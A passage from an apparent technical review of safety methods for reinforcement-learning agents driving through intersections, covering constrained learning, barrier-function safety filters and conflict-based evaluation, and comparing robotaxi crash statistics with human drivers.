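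The program also uses the critics to correct individual actions. When the estimate for a proposed action is above the limit, the program changes the acceleration and steering in small steps to lower the estimate, while trying to stay close to the original action. It stops when the estimate is within the limit or after 50 steps, and the car then carries out the last action even if its estimate is still above the limit. Each step changes an action by at most 0.02, so the total change is at most 1. If the program scales actions from −1 to 1, as is common, it can turn full acceleration into coasting but not into braking.

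An older kind of safety layer, which Li and colleagues also describe in their 2026 framework, corrects the action in one calculation by assuming that cost changes linearly with the action. Suppose the expected cost is 0.04 at constant speed and rises by 0.02 for each m/s² of acceleration. If the policy proposes 2 m/s² and the limit is 0.05, the layer reduces the acceleration to 0.5 m/s². Leng and colleagues chose repeated small steps because the linear assumption can be inaccurate.

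They tested their agent at a simulated unsignalized intersection with ten other cars. The collision rates in the table include leaving the road. Most of the agents use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that encourages exploration. One uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), and another uses constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the policy within the limit at each update.

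| Agent | Left turn | Straight | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| PPO with distance penalty | 31.4% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| SAC with collision penalty only | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| SAC with distance penalty | 17.6% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| SAC with multiplier | 17.4% | 11.6% | 8.8% |
| SAC with safety critics and correction | 13.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| SAC with attention | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
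| Full method | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The full method had far fewer collisions than the others, but much of the difference comes from its attention network, which learns which other cars matter most. Attention alone reduced the average collision rate from 15.9% to 4.3%. The safety critics and correction alone reduced it to 7.6%, and the standard multiplier only to 12.6%. Adding the safety method to the attention network reduced the rate from 4.3% to 1.6%. The gain was clearest in right turns. In left turns it was about as large as the variation between training runs, and the share of trips on which the car got stuck rose from zero to 1.4%.

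The comparison with the distance penalty is not a strong test of how penalties compare with limits. That penalty starts only when the vehicles are within 50 cm of each other. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is 0.05 s before contact, too late for braking to help. The constrained agents learned from predicted collisions, so the two groups differ in the danger signal they received as well as in whether it served as a penalty or a limit.

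The other cars in the simulation also look 2 s ahead and yield according to road priority, so the low collision rates do not show how the agent would cope with a driver who fails to yield.

### Separate limits for a cyclist and two cars

A single risk limit can hide a conflict between dangers. If a cyclist crosses in front of the ego vehicle while another car follows closely behind, braking protects the cyclist but increases the risk of a rear-end collision. At a junction with traffic lights, Lian and colleagues gave their agent separate limits for a cyclist who may run a red light, a car following 1 m behind and a car alongside.

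Each road user has two costs. A sparse cost of 50 applies only at a collision, so it counts the crashes that the designer wants to limit. A dense cost is proportional to the road user's risk measure, which combines TTC and harm, and gives the agent information before any crash. The reward also includes this risk measure and a collision penalty, so the agent still depends on hand-chosen weights.

With a standard multiplier for each cost, the policy updates can cancel out, because one pushes towards braking and another away from it. Lian and colleagues multiply each cost's influence by a further weight w between 0 and 1, which changes from moment to moment:

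w/(1 − w) ≈ λ × e^(ρ + 3Δ)

Here λ is the cost's multiplier, which is high if the agent has had trouble keeping that cost within its limit. The fixed priority ρ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. Δ measures current danger, mainly how far the chosen action is likely to raise the cost above its usual level.

With λ = 1 and Δ = 0, the weights are 50% for the cyclist, 18% for the car alongside and 12% for the car behind. If an action is likely to cause one unit more rear-end cost than usual, the weight for the car behind rises to 73%, so a normally less important danger can take priority when it becomes urgent. The program uses these weights only in training.

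| Collision with | PPO | PPO with standard multipliers | Changing priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| Car behind | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Car alongside | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Any of them | 44% | 23% | 9% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer collisions with the cyclist, while collisions with the car alongside became slightly more common than with standard multipliers. Without the fixed priorities, the total collision rate doubled to 18%, and the rate of collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%. The ride was jerkier than with standard multipliers, although the average speed was higher.

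Lian and colleagues evaluated each method on about 100 trips. With that many trips, the drop in collision rate from 23% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance. The best competing method, a variant of the standard multipliers, collided on 16.5% of trips, and the difference between that and 9% could more easily be due to chance.

The finished policy did not meet its limits. With a cost of 50 per collision, a limit of 0.1 allows one collision with each road user in 500 trips, or 0.2%. The measured rates of 2%, 3% and 4% are ten to twenty times as high. Constrained learning trains a policy toward its limits but does not guarantee that the finished policy will meet them.

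### Control barrier functions

The control barrier function, which Xu and Alrifaee turned into a penalty, more commonly serves in a safety filter that keeps the margin h from falling below zero while the car drives. The filter needs a model of the car to predict how each action would change h. For a car that has to be able to stop before the conflict zone, a suitable margin is

h = D − v²/(2b)

where D is the distance to the zone, v the speed and b the braking the car can rely on. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance that would remain after a full stop.

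A common rule lets h shrink by at most a fixed share in each step. Suppose the share is 20%, a step lasts 0.5 s and b is 5 m/s². At the start of the worked example, the ego is 20 m from the zone at 10 m/s, so its stopping distance is 10 m and h is 10 m. If it holds its speed for one step, D falls to 15 m and h to 5 m. The rule requires h to be at least 8 m, so the ego has to brake.

| Action in the first 0.5 s | h afterwards | Allowed |
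|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 5.0 m | no |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 7.7 m | no |
| Brake at 2.85 m/s² | 8.0 m | yes |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10.0 m | yes |

A typical filter picks the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes holding speed, the filter makes the ego car brake at 2.85 m/s² instead. As long as each step keeps at least 80% of the margin h, h stays above zero and the car can always stop in time. The share of the margin that each step may use up determines how early the car brakes. If that share were 50% instead of 20%, the car could hold its speed for the first step.

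This margin alone is not enough for a crossing. It falls below zero once the car can no longer stop before the zone, so the filter would never let the car in, even on an empty road. A designer also needs a rule for when the zone is free, which requires a forecast of how other cars will move.

The choice of margin matters too. Suppose the designer uses only the distance D as the margin, with a step of 0.1 s and the same 20% rule. At 10 m/s, the ego covers 1 m per step, which is less than 20% of D until it is 5 m from the zone, so the rule doesn't require braking before then. With a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², the ego needs 8.3 m to stop, so by that point no available action keeps it out of the zone.

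### A barrier that looks ahead until every car has stopped

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, identify this as a general flaw of rules that look only one step ahead. They instead predict what would happen if every car took its proposed action for one step and then braked as hard as possible along its route. The margin is the smallest clearance between two cars, or between a car and the edge of its lane, until all the cars have stopped. At 50 km/h, with braking of 6 m/s², the prediction covers about 2.5 s.

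Full braking is always a safe option under this rule, because if all cars could stop without touching one step ago, they can still do so by starting to brake now. The filter therefore looks for an action that satisfies the rule and is closer to the policy's proposal. Each car computes its own action after all cars have broadcast their positions, speeds and routes. For each pair of cars, the method divides the allowed reduction in margin between them, giving more to the car that is heading towards the other.

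Xu and colleagues also use the margin in training. Whenever an action would break the rule, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the violation. The researchers trained ten policies with this penalty, ten with a one-step barrier penalty and ten with a TTC penalty. Half of each group trained on the map of a German roundabout and half on the map of an unsignalized intersection. The researchers then tested every policy on both maps without a filter.

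| Penalty in training | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map | Cars reaching their exit per second, training map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Barrier until all cars stop | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

The longer prediction reduced collisions on the training map by more than 90%, while almost the same number of cars got through. The one-step barrier did little better than TTC there and worse on the other map. Its main advantage in the earlier study by Xu and Alrifaee was that it needed less tuning, which this comparison could not test because it used only one setting for each penalty. On an unfamiliar map, even the best policies had a collision about every 1.7 km.

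A filter addresses that problem because its rule does not depend on what the policy has learned. In simulations on both maps, the filter prevented all collisions under policies that were unsafe without it. Other filters allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or applied full braking far more often.

The filter can also run while the policy adapts to a new map, so the policy learns without crashing. But a policy that never experiences the result of a bad action may keep proposing it. Xu and colleagues therefore penalize the policy in proportion to how much the filter changes its action. They compared the resulting policies with human drivers in recorded roundabout traffic (1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving). With the filter on, the policies had a median travel time 14% shorter than the humans' and no collisions.

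### Learned decisions and fixed rules

A designer can also separate the two tasks so that the learned part never controls the car directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this in 2016 because a crash penalty large enough to ensure safety makes returns too noisy to learn from. Their policy learns only "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and, for every other car, whether to give way, go ahead or keep a distance. A planner that is not learned turns these desires into a path.

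The planner selects the path that best fits the desires from those that satisfy fixed safety rules. It favors paths on which the ego reaches the crossing point at least 0.5 s after the other car if the policy chooses to give way, or at least 0.5 s before it if the policy chooses to go first. In the worked example, the ego reaches the zone after 2.0 s and the other car after 2.5 s, which just meets the preference for going first. But the ego takes another 1.1 s to clear the zone, so the cars still collide. The fixed rules prevent this by excluding any path that brings the ego close to another car's predicted position at about the same time.

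These rules can only exclude collisions within the planned path. In the merging experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a path covered 1 s. With the same horizon in the worked example, the first plan to include a moment with both cars in the zone would be the one made at 1.5 s. That is too late, because the ego would then need to brake at 10 m/s². Either the learned part has to slow the car earlier, or the planner must require each path to end in a state from which the car can still stop.

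To make learning easier, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also divide the policy's decisions into a hierarchy, so that some parts can learn from episodes of 20 to 30 steps instead of 250. They present their experiment as a demonstration and do not compare their method with others, so the experiment does not show how much safety the split adds.

The system in *Act Better by Timing* mixes the action of a learned agent with that of a cautious rule, which waits at the stop line until it predicts no conflict. A second learned agent decides how soon the car should act, and the learned action gets more weight the sooner that is. At an unsignalized intersection in simulation, the system succeeded on 90.9% of trips, compared with 67.4% for SAC alone, but took 26 s to cross instead of 18 s. Li and colleagues do not report how the cautious rule performs alone, so the contribution of learning is unclear.

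Averaging two safe actions can also be dangerous. In the worked example, the ego vehicle avoids the collision if it accelerates at 2 m/s² or brakes at 2.5 m/s². The average of the two is braking at 0.25 m/s², which results in a collision.

### What the guarantees assume

Xu and colleagues prove their guarantee mathematically, but it applies only if all cars cooperate, communicate without delay and move as the model predicts. Human drivers at an ordinary intersection break the assumption that all cars cooperate.

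At its loosest setting, the filter requires only that all cars could still stop without touching. In the worked example, the ego can stop before the zone until it is 8.3 m away, at 1.17 s. At that moment the other car is 16 m from the zone and needs 12 m to stop, so the filter lets the ego continue. If the other car has the same filter, it brakes. If a distracted human is driving it at a constant 12 m/s, it reaches the zone at 2.5 s, while the ego is still inside. The ego can no longer stop in time, and even accelerating at the model's maximum of 3 m/s² would not get it out before 2.7 s.

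The assumption about braking is easier to check but just as important. A car 12 m from the zone at 10 m/s can stop 2 m short of it by braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake only at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and enters the zone, although the filter classified it as safe. A designer can assume a lower braking rate b, but the car then has to slow down earlier on dry roads too.

Sensing errors reduce the margin. Xu and colleagues require a clearance of 10 cm between cars, which a car at 12 m/s covers in less than 0.01 s, so even a short delay in its broadcast uses up the clearance. The calculation omits any car without a transmitter. The agent trained by Lian and colleagues also receives exact positions and speeds from the simulator, and they list sensor noise and hidden road users as open problems.

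In constrained learning, the risk estimates depend on how drivers behave in the simulator, even though the method does not explicitly assume that others will brake. Leng and colleagues trained their critics in traffic where cars yield by priority, so the critics may underestimate the danger from a driver who does not yield.

A filter can instead assume that other drivers will not brake and may even speed up. It would then let the ego enter only if the ego could clear the intersection before any other car could reach it. Such a filter would be prone to the same excess caution as Kamran and colleagues' rule-based policy, which never crossed when its sensors reached only 40 m.

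## Whether anticipatory signals reduce conflicts in simulation and on the road

Researchers usually test danger signals by counting collisions in a simulator. Collision counts don't show how often an agent came close to hitting another car. Only one of the six simulation studies in the table counts conflicts. The column on training runs shows how many times the researchers trained each agent from a new random starting point. Without several runs, it is hard to tell how much of a result is luck.

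| Study | Simulator | Other drivers | Compared with | Does only the danger signal differ? | Training runs | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | CARLA | random speeds and lanes | collision-only reward, hand-written rule | no, the speed reward differs too | not stated | successful crossings |
| Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) | CARLA | random speeds and positions | same reward without the risk term | yes | not stated | collisions |
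| Leng and colleagues | Highway-Env | yield by priority | same network without the safety method | partly | five in the text, three in the captions | collisions |
| Dong and Guo | SUMO | same learned policy near the junction | same agent without the risk predictor | yes | not stated, three sets of test seeds | collisions |
| Xu and colleagues | connected cars on two maps | same learned policy | other danger penalties | yes, but every agent has a penalty | ten | collisions |
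| *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* | CARLA | simulated human drivers | two controllers of other kinds | no | not stated | conflicts |

The study that counts conflicts simulates three junctions in Japan: one with traffic lights, a ramp that merges into a fast road, and a T-junction without lights. A roadside computer drives six of the 20 cars, and the simulator drives the other 14 like human drivers. At each training step, the reward deducts 2e^(−TTC/3) points for every nearby pair of cars, where TTC is the time to collision. The penalty is about 0.7 points at a TTC of 3 s and 1.4 at 1 s. As printed, the TTC formula divides the distance between two cars by their relative speed without checking that they are approaching, so cars that have already passed each other can also incur the penalty.

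Over 2,000 crossings, the roadside system had fewer conflicts per crossing than both Autoware, an open-source driving system, and a rule-based controller from CARLA. The paper shows the conflict rates only in graphs and does not define how close an encounter must be to count as a conflict. The comparison is also weak evidence of the TTC penalty's effect, because the roadside computer sees the whole junction and coordinates its six cars, while each Autoware car decides alone from its own sensor data. Other versions of the roadside system, trained without pretraining, without attention layers or with pooled training data, all kept the penalty, so they do not isolate its effect either.

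The only study that counts conflicts therefore does not isolate the effect of the danger signal. The studies that come closest to doing so count only collisions, and most of their results show a reduction. The risk term of Abouelazm and colleagues cut collisions by about 42%, and the safety method of Leng and colleagues cut the collision rate from 4.3% to 1.6%. The reliability of these figures depends on the number of collisions they are based on, the number of training runs and the behaviour of the simulated drivers.

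### Small percentages and few training runs

In Dong and Guo's ablation, the full method had a collision rate of 0.061%, or about two collisions if 3,000 cars crossed. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true averages reasonably compatible with that count, is 0.24 to 7.2 collisions per test, or 0.008% to 0.24% of 3,000 cars. Two or fewer collisions would occur in only 2.5% of tests if the true average were 7.2, and two or more would occur in only 2.5% if it were 0.24.

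The true collision rate could therefore be anywhere from an eighth of the measured rate to four times that rate. This range easily includes the rates of the two agents that lacked the predictor or its biased attention.

Leng and colleagues report the statistically clearest improvement in the table, with enough collisions for a firmer result. Their percentages correspond to 65 collisions in 1,500 test trips without the safety method (95% interval 3.3% to 5.5%) and 24 with it (1.0% to 2.4%). The intervals do not overlap. If the paper's error values are standard deviations across training runs, the average collision rate varied by about 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points from run to run, well below the gap of 2.7 points. But the comparison removes the danger estimate, the multiplier and the correction of actions together, so the benefit can only be attributed to the combination.

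The main uncertainty in the 2025 result from Abouelazm and colleagues is the number of training runs. In their 2026 follow-up, the baseline agent's collision rate had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in the lightest traffic. If the 2025 agents varied as much and each had only one training run, the 95% interval for the difference between two agents would extend 1.96 × 8 × √2, or about 22 points, to either side. The measured drop was 15.9 points, so the interval would run from a rise of 6 points to a drop of 38. Five runs of each agent would narrow it to about 10 points on either side, enough to distinguish a drop of that size from no change.

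### Tuning that favours the new method

Researchers often try several weights for the method they propose and report the best one. If they train the baseline only once, the comparison unfairly favors their method, even if they don't intend it to.

Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good weights, and the collision rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten runs will have a collision rate 12 points below that of a typical run. Compared with a baseline trained once, the new method would appear to prevent 12 collisions per 100 trips even if it had no real benefit. Retraining the chosen setting from new random starting points and reporting only those runs removes this bias. The baseline also needs as many tuning attempts as the new method, because some weights really are better than others.

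*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* reports tuning the weights over repeated training runs, with priority given to avoiding collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues chose most of their risk parameters to match those of RSS, which leaves less room for such tuning. However, they tuned the weight of 50 for the end of a trip by experiment and used the same value for every agent. A value that works well with the risk term may be too low without it, because only the collision penalty then discourages collisions. Training the agent without the risk term at several collision penalties would show how much of the improvement a larger penalty could achieve.

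Xu and Alrifaee avoided this kind of selection by averaging the scores over every setting they tried, but such an average depends on which settings the researchers include.

### Simulated drivers who make room

Simulated drivers who brake for the ego vehicle can prevent the collisions that its mistakes would otherwise cause. In the worked example, suppose the ego holds 10 m/s and never reacts to the other car. Its rear leaves the conflict zone after 3.1 s. At 12 m/s, the other car would cover 37.2 m in that time, 7.2 m more than its distance to the zone. If the other driver starts to brake after t seconds, the deceleration that avoids the collision is

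a = 2 × 7.2 / (3.1 − t)²

| Other driver starts braking after | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 2 s | 12 m/s² |

In this example, a driver who reacts at once barely has to slow down, but one who looks away for two seconds cannot avoid the crash. Leng and colleagues' simulated drivers look 2 s ahead and yield by priority, so one of them would notice the danger after about 0.7 s and brake at 2.4 m/s². The simulator would record a safe crossing even though the ego vehicle did nothing to avoid a collision.

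The ratio between two agents' collision rates may still be right if simulated drivers yield equally often to both. Suppose one agent enters the intersection dangerously on 10% of trips and another on 4%, and simulated drivers prevent nine in ten of the collisions that would result. The collision rates are then 1% and 0.4%. The second agent is still 2.5 times as safe as the first, although both appear ten times safer than they would among drivers who never react.

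The ratio becomes unreliable when an agent learns to rely on other drivers yielding. A danger signal such as constant-speed time-to-collision (TTC) can encourage this, because TTC jumps to infinity once the other driver has slowed enough. An agent that keeps going and forces the other driver to brake may therefore receive only a short penalty and finish its crossing sooner. The same behavior would cause crashes among drivers who sometimes fail to brake.

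Simulated drivers who never react distort the results in the other direction. In the simulations of Isele and colleagues and of Xie and Liu, the other cars never braked for the ego vehicle, so a mistake that an attentive human driver would easily correct could count as a crash. An agent trained this way may also learn to wait for larger gaps than any human driver would need. A more informative test would vary how quickly the other drivers react, include some who do not react at all, and record how hard the other drivers had to brake. In the example above, that record would show whether the ego vehicle slowed down itself or relied on another driver to brake.

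### Training and testing on the same measure

An agent trained to keep a threat measure low will usually score well on that measure. A good score confirms that the agent learned its task, but the measure may miss other dangers.

Two measures can also be more alike than their names suggest. If a car closes on the one ahead at a speed of Δv, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash is

Δv/(2 × TTC)

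A policy that keeps time to collision (TTC) high without increasing the closing speed also lowers the required deceleration. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* penalizes low TTC in training and measures comfort by required deceleration in its tests. The roadside system had the lowest average required deceleration and the smallest variation, as one would expect from the TTC penalty in its reward.

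Evaluating an agent with a measure from a different family than its training penalty is a harder test. An agent with a constant-speed TTC penalty receives no penalty in the near miss, where the other car starts 40 m from the zone. A TTC-based evaluation also finds no conflict there, but a PET-based evaluation would count one.

Abouelazm and colleagues' cumulative rewards raise a similar problem. At the lowest traffic density, the agent with the risk term averaged 0.78 and the agent without it averaged 0.21. If the researchers scored both agents by the complete reward, only one of them had trained on that reward. If they scored each agent by its own reward, the two numbers are on different scales. Route progress and the collision rate avoid this problem because neither depends on how the paper defines risk. The agent with the risk term also covered more of its route on average, 79% compared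 with 72%.

### Do fewer conflicts mean fewer crashes?

The main argument for counting conflicts is that they are much more common than collisions. Showing that Dong and Guo's predictor lowers the collision rate from 0.068% to 0.061% would take about a million cars per agent. If conflicts were 100 times as common as collisions and fell by the same proportion, about 10,000 cars per agent would be enough.

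This is only useful if conflicts and crashes fall together. The expected number of crashes is

crashes = conflicts × share of conflicts that end in a crash

Conflict counts can stand in for crash counts only if the proportion of conflicts that lead to crashes stays roughly the same. *PRISA* cites a correlation between simulated conflicts and recorded crashes, which supports using conflicts to compare junctions with traffic lights. The correlation is weaker evidence about the effect of changing the driver, partly because traffic volume affects both counts. If one junction has twice the traffic of another, it may also have twice as many conflicts and twice as many crashes, and the two counts will correlate even if nothing else connects them. A controller that halves the conflicts at a junction without changing the traffic might not halve the crashes.

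The share of conflicts that end in a crash can also differ between human and automated drivers. Suppose human drivers have ten conflicts per 1,000 crossings and one conflict in 10,000 ends in a crash, which gives one crash per million crossings. An automated vehicle might have only five conflicts per 1,000 crossings, but if one in 4,000 of them ends in a crash, it has 1.25 crashes per million crossings. This could happen if most of its remaining conflicts come from failures to detect the other car, because it doesn't brake in those cases. Conversely, a vehicle that reacts faster than a human can safely accept smaller gaps, so it may have more conflicts but fewer crashes.

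Extreme value theory can estimate this share from the conflicts themselves. A common version looks at how far TTC fell below a threshold u in each conflict, and estimates the share that reach a TTC of zero as

P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the typical size of the shortfall and ξ describes how quickly larger shortfalls become rare. Suppose u is 1.5 s and σ is 0.3 s. The estimate then depends heavily on ξ:

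| ξ | Conflicts that end in a crash |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 |
| close to 0 | 1 in 148 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.2 | none |

With 100 recorded conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. Two controllers with the same true crash risk could therefore receive estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. Estimating ξ to within 0.01 would take about 10,000 conflicts. The method also assumes that crashes follow the same pattern as near misses, which is doubtful for a crash in which one driver never saw the other.

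Another difficulty is that most simulators count every contact as one collision, regardless of severity. Many contacts on public roads are trivial. Waymo reports that in 41% of its recorded vehicle crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by more than 1 mph. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. An agent that replaces one serious crash with two light touches is probably safer, even though its collision count is higher. Recording the speed at impact, as some of the reward functions already require, would let researchers distinguish serious crashes from light contacts.

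### A trial with one real car

The roadside system is also the only one of the six in the table that its developers tested with a physical car. They set it up at an intersection on the campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo, with a lidar scanner beside the road and a computer that runs the learned policy. When a car comes within 25 m of the centre of the intersection, the computer takes over its steering and speed. At 10 m/s, the car is then 2.5 s from the centre.

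The researchers used one real car and one simulated in a computer model of the junction, which let them stage encounters on a busy campus without risking a crash. They tested two routes, one where the cars' paths crossed and one where they merged.

The paper reports measurements from a scenario where a pedestrian enters an area hidden from the car's sensors. In the baseline, the roadside scanner sent the same information about the pedestrian, but Autoware planned the car's response on board.

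| | Planning on board | Roadside control |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a decision | 74 ms | 42 ms |
| Distance to the pedestrian when stopped | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time spent stopped | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Total time to cross | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |

The car under roadside control braked earlier and more smoothly, kept a larger distance, and still finished sooner. The stopping distances varied by about 1 m under roadside control and 0.3 m in the baseline, which is small compared with the 5.3 m difference between the two. The paper does not state how many times the researchers repeated the test.

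Faster computing explains almost none of that difference. At 10 m/s, a car covers only 0.3 m in the 32 ms that the roadside computer saved. Detecting the pedestrian, sending the command and starting to brake take about another 137 ms. The earlier braking must therefore come mainly from the decisions themselves.

Those decisions came from a policy trained with the TTC penalty, a collision penalty of 50 points, recorded human driving and central coordination. Autoware differs from that policy in all four respects. Testing the effect of the TTC penalty would require training a second policy without it and running both on the same car. As described, the TTC penalty applies to pairs of vehicles, but the measured distance is to a pedestrian, so the link between the two is indirect.

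The trial also shows that a policy trained in CARLA can control a real car despite wireless network delays, at least on one campus. It provides less evidence about negotiation between drivers, because the same roadside computer controlled both the real and the virtual car.

### Measuring conflicts in the field

A direct comparison on public roads would involve recording how automated and human drivers pass through the same junction. Roadside cameras or lidar can measure post-encroachment time (PET) for both without access to any car's software. The results still need careful interpretation because PET depends on which vehicle goes first.

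When the automated car goes second, it largely controls the post-encroachment time (PET). Suppose it waits 2 m before the conflict zone and accelerates at 2 m/s² as soon as the other car leaves the zone. It enters 1.4 s later. With a threshold of 1.5 s, this would count as a conflict, although the car was stationary until the zone was clear. Accelerating at 1 m/s² instead would give a PET of 2 s and no conflict, without making the crossing noticeably safer.

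When the automated car crosses first, post-encroachment time (PET) depends on the driver who crosses second. A human who expects the automated car to hesitate may approach more slowly and leave a larger gap, or may try to get through ahead of it. The field study would therefore have to report crossings where the automated car went first separately from those where it went second. It would also have to count the crossings where the car met other traffic, since a car that drives mainly at quiet times will have few conflicts per crossing however it behaves.

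Conflict counts also need to use the same time-to-collision (TTC) threshold for human-driven and automated vehicles, but the 2024 study of traffic signals set a lower one for automated vehicles.

### Robotaxi crashes by type

Robotaxis now cover enough distance for their operators to count crashes instead of conflicts. Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. Both numbers include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

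The reduction differs widely between types of crash. In the table, "expected" is the estimate for human drivers. Waymo's page calls rear-end crashes "front-to-rear".

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected | Injury crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes expected | Airbag crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 (−96%) | 241 | 12 (−95%) |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 (−48%) | 57 | 34 (−41%) |
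| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 (−82%) | 23 | 3 (−87%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 (−97%) | 54 | 0 (−100%) |

Intersection crashes make up about 40% of the injury crashes expected for human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. Rear-end crashes make up 17% of the expected total but nearly half of Waymo's. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, an earlier analysis by the company, found the same 96% reduction in intersection crashes with injuries over 56.7 million miles through January 2025, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

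These figures combine intersections with and without traffic lights. Some of the reduction may come from Waymo's cars never running red lights, which has little to do with negotiating who goes first. The results are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have few intersection crashes, but weaker evidence about unsignalized intersections.

The estimates for human drivers also depend on an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of minor injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human figures accordingly. If it does so by dividing by 0.68, then without the adjustment the overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, and the rear-end reduction would be 23% instead of 48%. The intersection reduction would still be about 95%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the rear-end reduction for those crashes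 is 41%. The size of the rear-end reduction is therefore less certain than that of the intersection reduction.

Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo's incident rate with police records from the same areas for 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even very minor contacts, which human drivers often don't report. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name.

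Using this method, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Accounting only for chance in that count, the interval for the reduction is about 59% to 75%. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

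The choice of streets may explain part of the weaker result in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its estimate for the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. If the cars spend more time on crowded central streets than human drivers do, that average understates how often humans would crash on the same streets, which makes the cars look worse by comparison. The two analyses share some data, since both use Waymo's crash reports and published mileage.

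In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers are in each role about equally often. With these reductions, another driver would have hit Waymo's car in about 87% of its rear-end crashes.

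A cautious car may brake unnecessarily and cause the driver behind to hit it. Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile than human-driven ones, so any unnecessary braking has not raised their rate above the human level. The smaller reduction in these crashes would be expected even without such braking, because a car has less control over the driver behind it than over its own distance to the car ahead. The crash counts alone are not enough to determine whether gentler braking would have prevented more of these crashes.

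### Why crash records cannot identify a training signal

The 96% reduction in intersection crashes is consistent with Waymo's cars anticipating danger, but they also differ from the human drivers in the comparison in many other ways. In an interview with Claims Journal (2026), Teoh agreed that some of the advantage could come from the absence of drunk driving, distraction and, as far as the researchers know, speeding. A car that obeyed the speed limit and watched every direction at once would avoid many crashes even if its developers had never used a risk penalty.

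The crash records describe the whole system, including its sensors, maps, fixed rules, learned components and choice of routes. They also combine several years of driving, during which the company changed its software. If one version learned from a risk penalty and another from recorded human driving with a safety filter, crashes from both would be counted in the same total.

Comparing robotaxi companies with each other would avoid some of the differences between human drivers and machines, but Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. Even with complete mileage data, two companies would differ in much more than their training signals.

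Early avoidance is also hard to distinguish from late reaction in crash counts. A car can avoid an intersection crash by slowing down well before the conflict zone or by braking hard after entering too early, and neither case appears in the crash record. Telling them apart would require the speed and position of both vehicles during the approach, including in the many encounters that ended safely.

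Neither the Tokyo trial nor the robotaxi studies isolate the effect of a danger signal. To isolate it on the road, a company would have to run two versions of its software that differ only in that signal and assign them to trips at random. Waymo's cars had 15 intersection crashes with injuries in 271.3 million miles. If one version crashed at this rate and the other at half that rate, each would have to drive about 430 million miles, with about 24 crashes for the first and 12 for the second, before the difference reached two standard errors. The company would have to keep the worse version on the road throughout. A randomized test that counts conflicts would need far less driving, but what it showed about crashes would depend on how well those conflicts predict them.
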